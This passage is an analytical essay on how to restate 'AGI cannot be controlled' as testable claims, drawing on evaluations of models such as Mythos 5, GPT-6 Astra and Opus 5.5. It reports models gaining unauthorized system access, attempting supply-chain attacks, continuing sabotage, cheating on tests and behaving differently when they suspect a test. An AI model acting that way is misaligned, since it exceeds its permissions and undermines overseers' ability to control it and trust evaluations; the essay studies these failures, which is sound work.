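Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they may have behaved well because they recognized the test. They considered the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful in a real setting, since it stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

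Clearer instructions also made attacks much less common. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave and added one sentence ruling out anything not listed as part of the task. This reduced the number of runs with attacks from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. How controllable a model appears therefore depends partly on how carefully people instruct it.

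The rate also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to do anything similar, so a rate of four in 481 million is weak reassurance. In the UK AISI test, where every agent had open internet access and a hard task, the rate for Mythos 5 was 9 in 43.

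### One claim restated four ways

Restating "AGI cannot be controlled" for actual systems requires a threshold for "controlled". Suppose a system counts as controlled if it stays within the limits of its task in at least 99 percent of runs. This standard is stricter than being able to switch the system off, but much less strict than the complete certainty Yampolskiy asks for.

| Restated claim | What would refute it | Evidence | What is lost |
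|---|---|---|---|
| *One model, one setup:* Mythos 5 was not controlled in UK AISI's July 2026 setup | Many more runs in the same setup with almost no violations | Violations in 9 of 43 runs | Every other model and setup |
| *A date:* no AI agent released by December 5, 2026 can be controlled | One such agent that passes | Opus 5.5 had no attacks in 300 simulated runs, but may have recognized the test | All later systems |
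| *A method:* no agent trained the way current ones are can be controlled | One such agent that passes, whenever it appears | Similar bad reasoning in several models, but very different rates of attack | Systems built in other ways |
| *A capability level:* no system better than 99 percent of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks can be controlled | One system above that level that passes | Only trends among existing models, which conflict | Less capable systems, and the reason control would fail |

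If Mythos 5 broke its limits in only 1 percent of runs in this setup, nine or more violations in 43 independent runs would happen less than once in a billion experiments. But the runs weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used what others had left online. If most of the nine runs amount to a single event, they are much weaker evidence of a high rate. The later simulations are more convincing evidence of a high rate because they covered a wide range of scenarios, although the scenarios weren't real.

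This version also replaces "cannot be" with "was not". Tighter limits on internet access could have prevented much of the harm that Mythos 5 attempted, whatever its inclinations. Showing that Mythos 5 cannot be controlled would require ruling out every practical combination of instructions, monitoring and restrictions, which nobody has tried to do.

If the prediction is restated to cover all models released by a date, it has to be limited to agents, because otherwise a chatbot with no tools would probably refute it. Opus 5.5 is the best candidate for a counterexample. If it attacked in 1 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no attacks in 300 independent runs would be only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Opus 5.5 therefore seems to pass in these scenarios, but that doesn't establish how it would behave if it were sure nobody was testing it.

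Proving this version would take much more work than refuting it, because it covers every agent that companies have released. Even a proof would not cover the systems that worry most people who say "AGI cannot be controlled".

A prediction about **all systems built by a given method** includes future systems and suggests a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks even when they reason badly. If so, the next model trained this way may have the same fault. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they lack details of how the companies trained the models.

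It is hard to decide how precisely to describe the training method. "Text prediction followed by reinforcement learning" probably describes all eight models in the table, and their rates range from 0 to 60 percent, so something more specific must matter. But a description of every detail of Mythos 5's training would apply only to Mythos 5. A useful description would identify the part of training that causes the problem, which researchers outside the companies can't yet identify.

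**All systems above a capability level.** The table takes the Exceptional level for this restatement from Morris and colleagues' grid. OpenAI's models fit the idea that more capable systems are harder to control. Souly and colleagues reported that the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models don't fit this idea because, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 equaled or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on all of its reported cybersecurity tests but attacked no more often than they did.

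In a separate study of cheating on cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found that every model it tested cheated at least occasionally, and that more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less. It concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Capability alone therefore looks like a poor predictor of misbehavior, but it may still be a good predictor of how much damage misbehavior could do, which is itself a reason for caution about more capable systems.

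### What a warning has to cover

A strong objection to restating warnings this way is that a warning is useful only if it comes before the thing it warns about. Ellen notes that building AGI and watching whether people die would test its safety directly, but that the test would be too dangerous to run. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the first named system to provide clear evidence for their claim would also be the last. Even an accurate list of results for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra can't convey that concern.

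If a prediction of loss of control doesn't specify which systems it covers, no evidence can refute it as long as its defenders dismiss every controllable system as not really AGI. They could still cite the July incident as support, even though they would not have counted an obedient Mythos 5 as evidence against the prediction. Optimists can likewise make their claims irrefutable by blaming the test setup for every failure and crediting the model with every success.

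A warning can include future systems and still have a clear domain. Engineers can warn that no bridge of a certain design will carry more than 40 tons, including bridges that nobody has built, because they have a theory of what makes such bridges fail and have tested it on smaller loads. A warning about AI has the same form when it is restated to specify systems by method or capability level, but it lacks a comparably well-tested theory. The people giving the warning should therefore state how confident they are in the cause they propose.

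How much evidence to demand also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. If losing control would be catastrophic, a 5 percent chance that a claim about it is true could justify expensive precautions, though not calling the claim established. Someone can reasonably support strict limits on a future system while doubting that control is impossible.

### When a result carries over to the next model

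Developers already rely on evidence from older models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it cited that report in rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. This inference can be reasonable, but only if there is reason to expect the new model to resemble the old ones.

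The best reason to expect one model's behavior to recur in another is a shared cause. If Mythos 5 made excuses because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so, and a developer trains the next model with the same rewards, we should expect more excuses. If the developer changes the rewards, the same diagnosis predicts fewer excuses, and testing the new model will help show whether the diagnosis was correct.

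A steady trend can also help, even if nobody knows the cause. A forecaster who saw OpenAI's three results would have expected a high rate from its next model. But three points are very few, and a trend for one company may not hold for another. The rate rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, and anyone who had extended that rise would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5.1. UK AISI saw a similar reversal in a test that put Claude models in the middle of an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Opus 4.6 continued in 3 percent of cases and Mythos Preview in 7 percent, while Opus 4.7 never did.

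New abilities can make an old result misleading. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulations, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that attacking would be wrong or outside the task. Suppose a model tries to exceed its limits in half of its runs and obstacles stop 90 percent of those attempts, so it succeeds in 5 percent of runs. A more capable successor with the same inclinations that is stopped in only half of its attempts would succeed in 25 percent of runs. Anthropic's risk report lists possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

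Tests also become less informative as models get better at recognizing them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95 percent of runs, evaluators will see misbehavior in only 0.5 percent of all runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, which evaluators would need to know to decide how far to adjust the results.

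One name may refer to several versions of a system. One of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which may have behaved differently from the version customers later used. Developers can also change a model's instructions, tools or safety filters without changing its name. If Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 as an unannounced update to Mythos 5, people might still quote the 60 percent figure for a model that scored 0.3. A result should therefore include the exact version, the test setup and the date, and a major update is a reason to run the test again.
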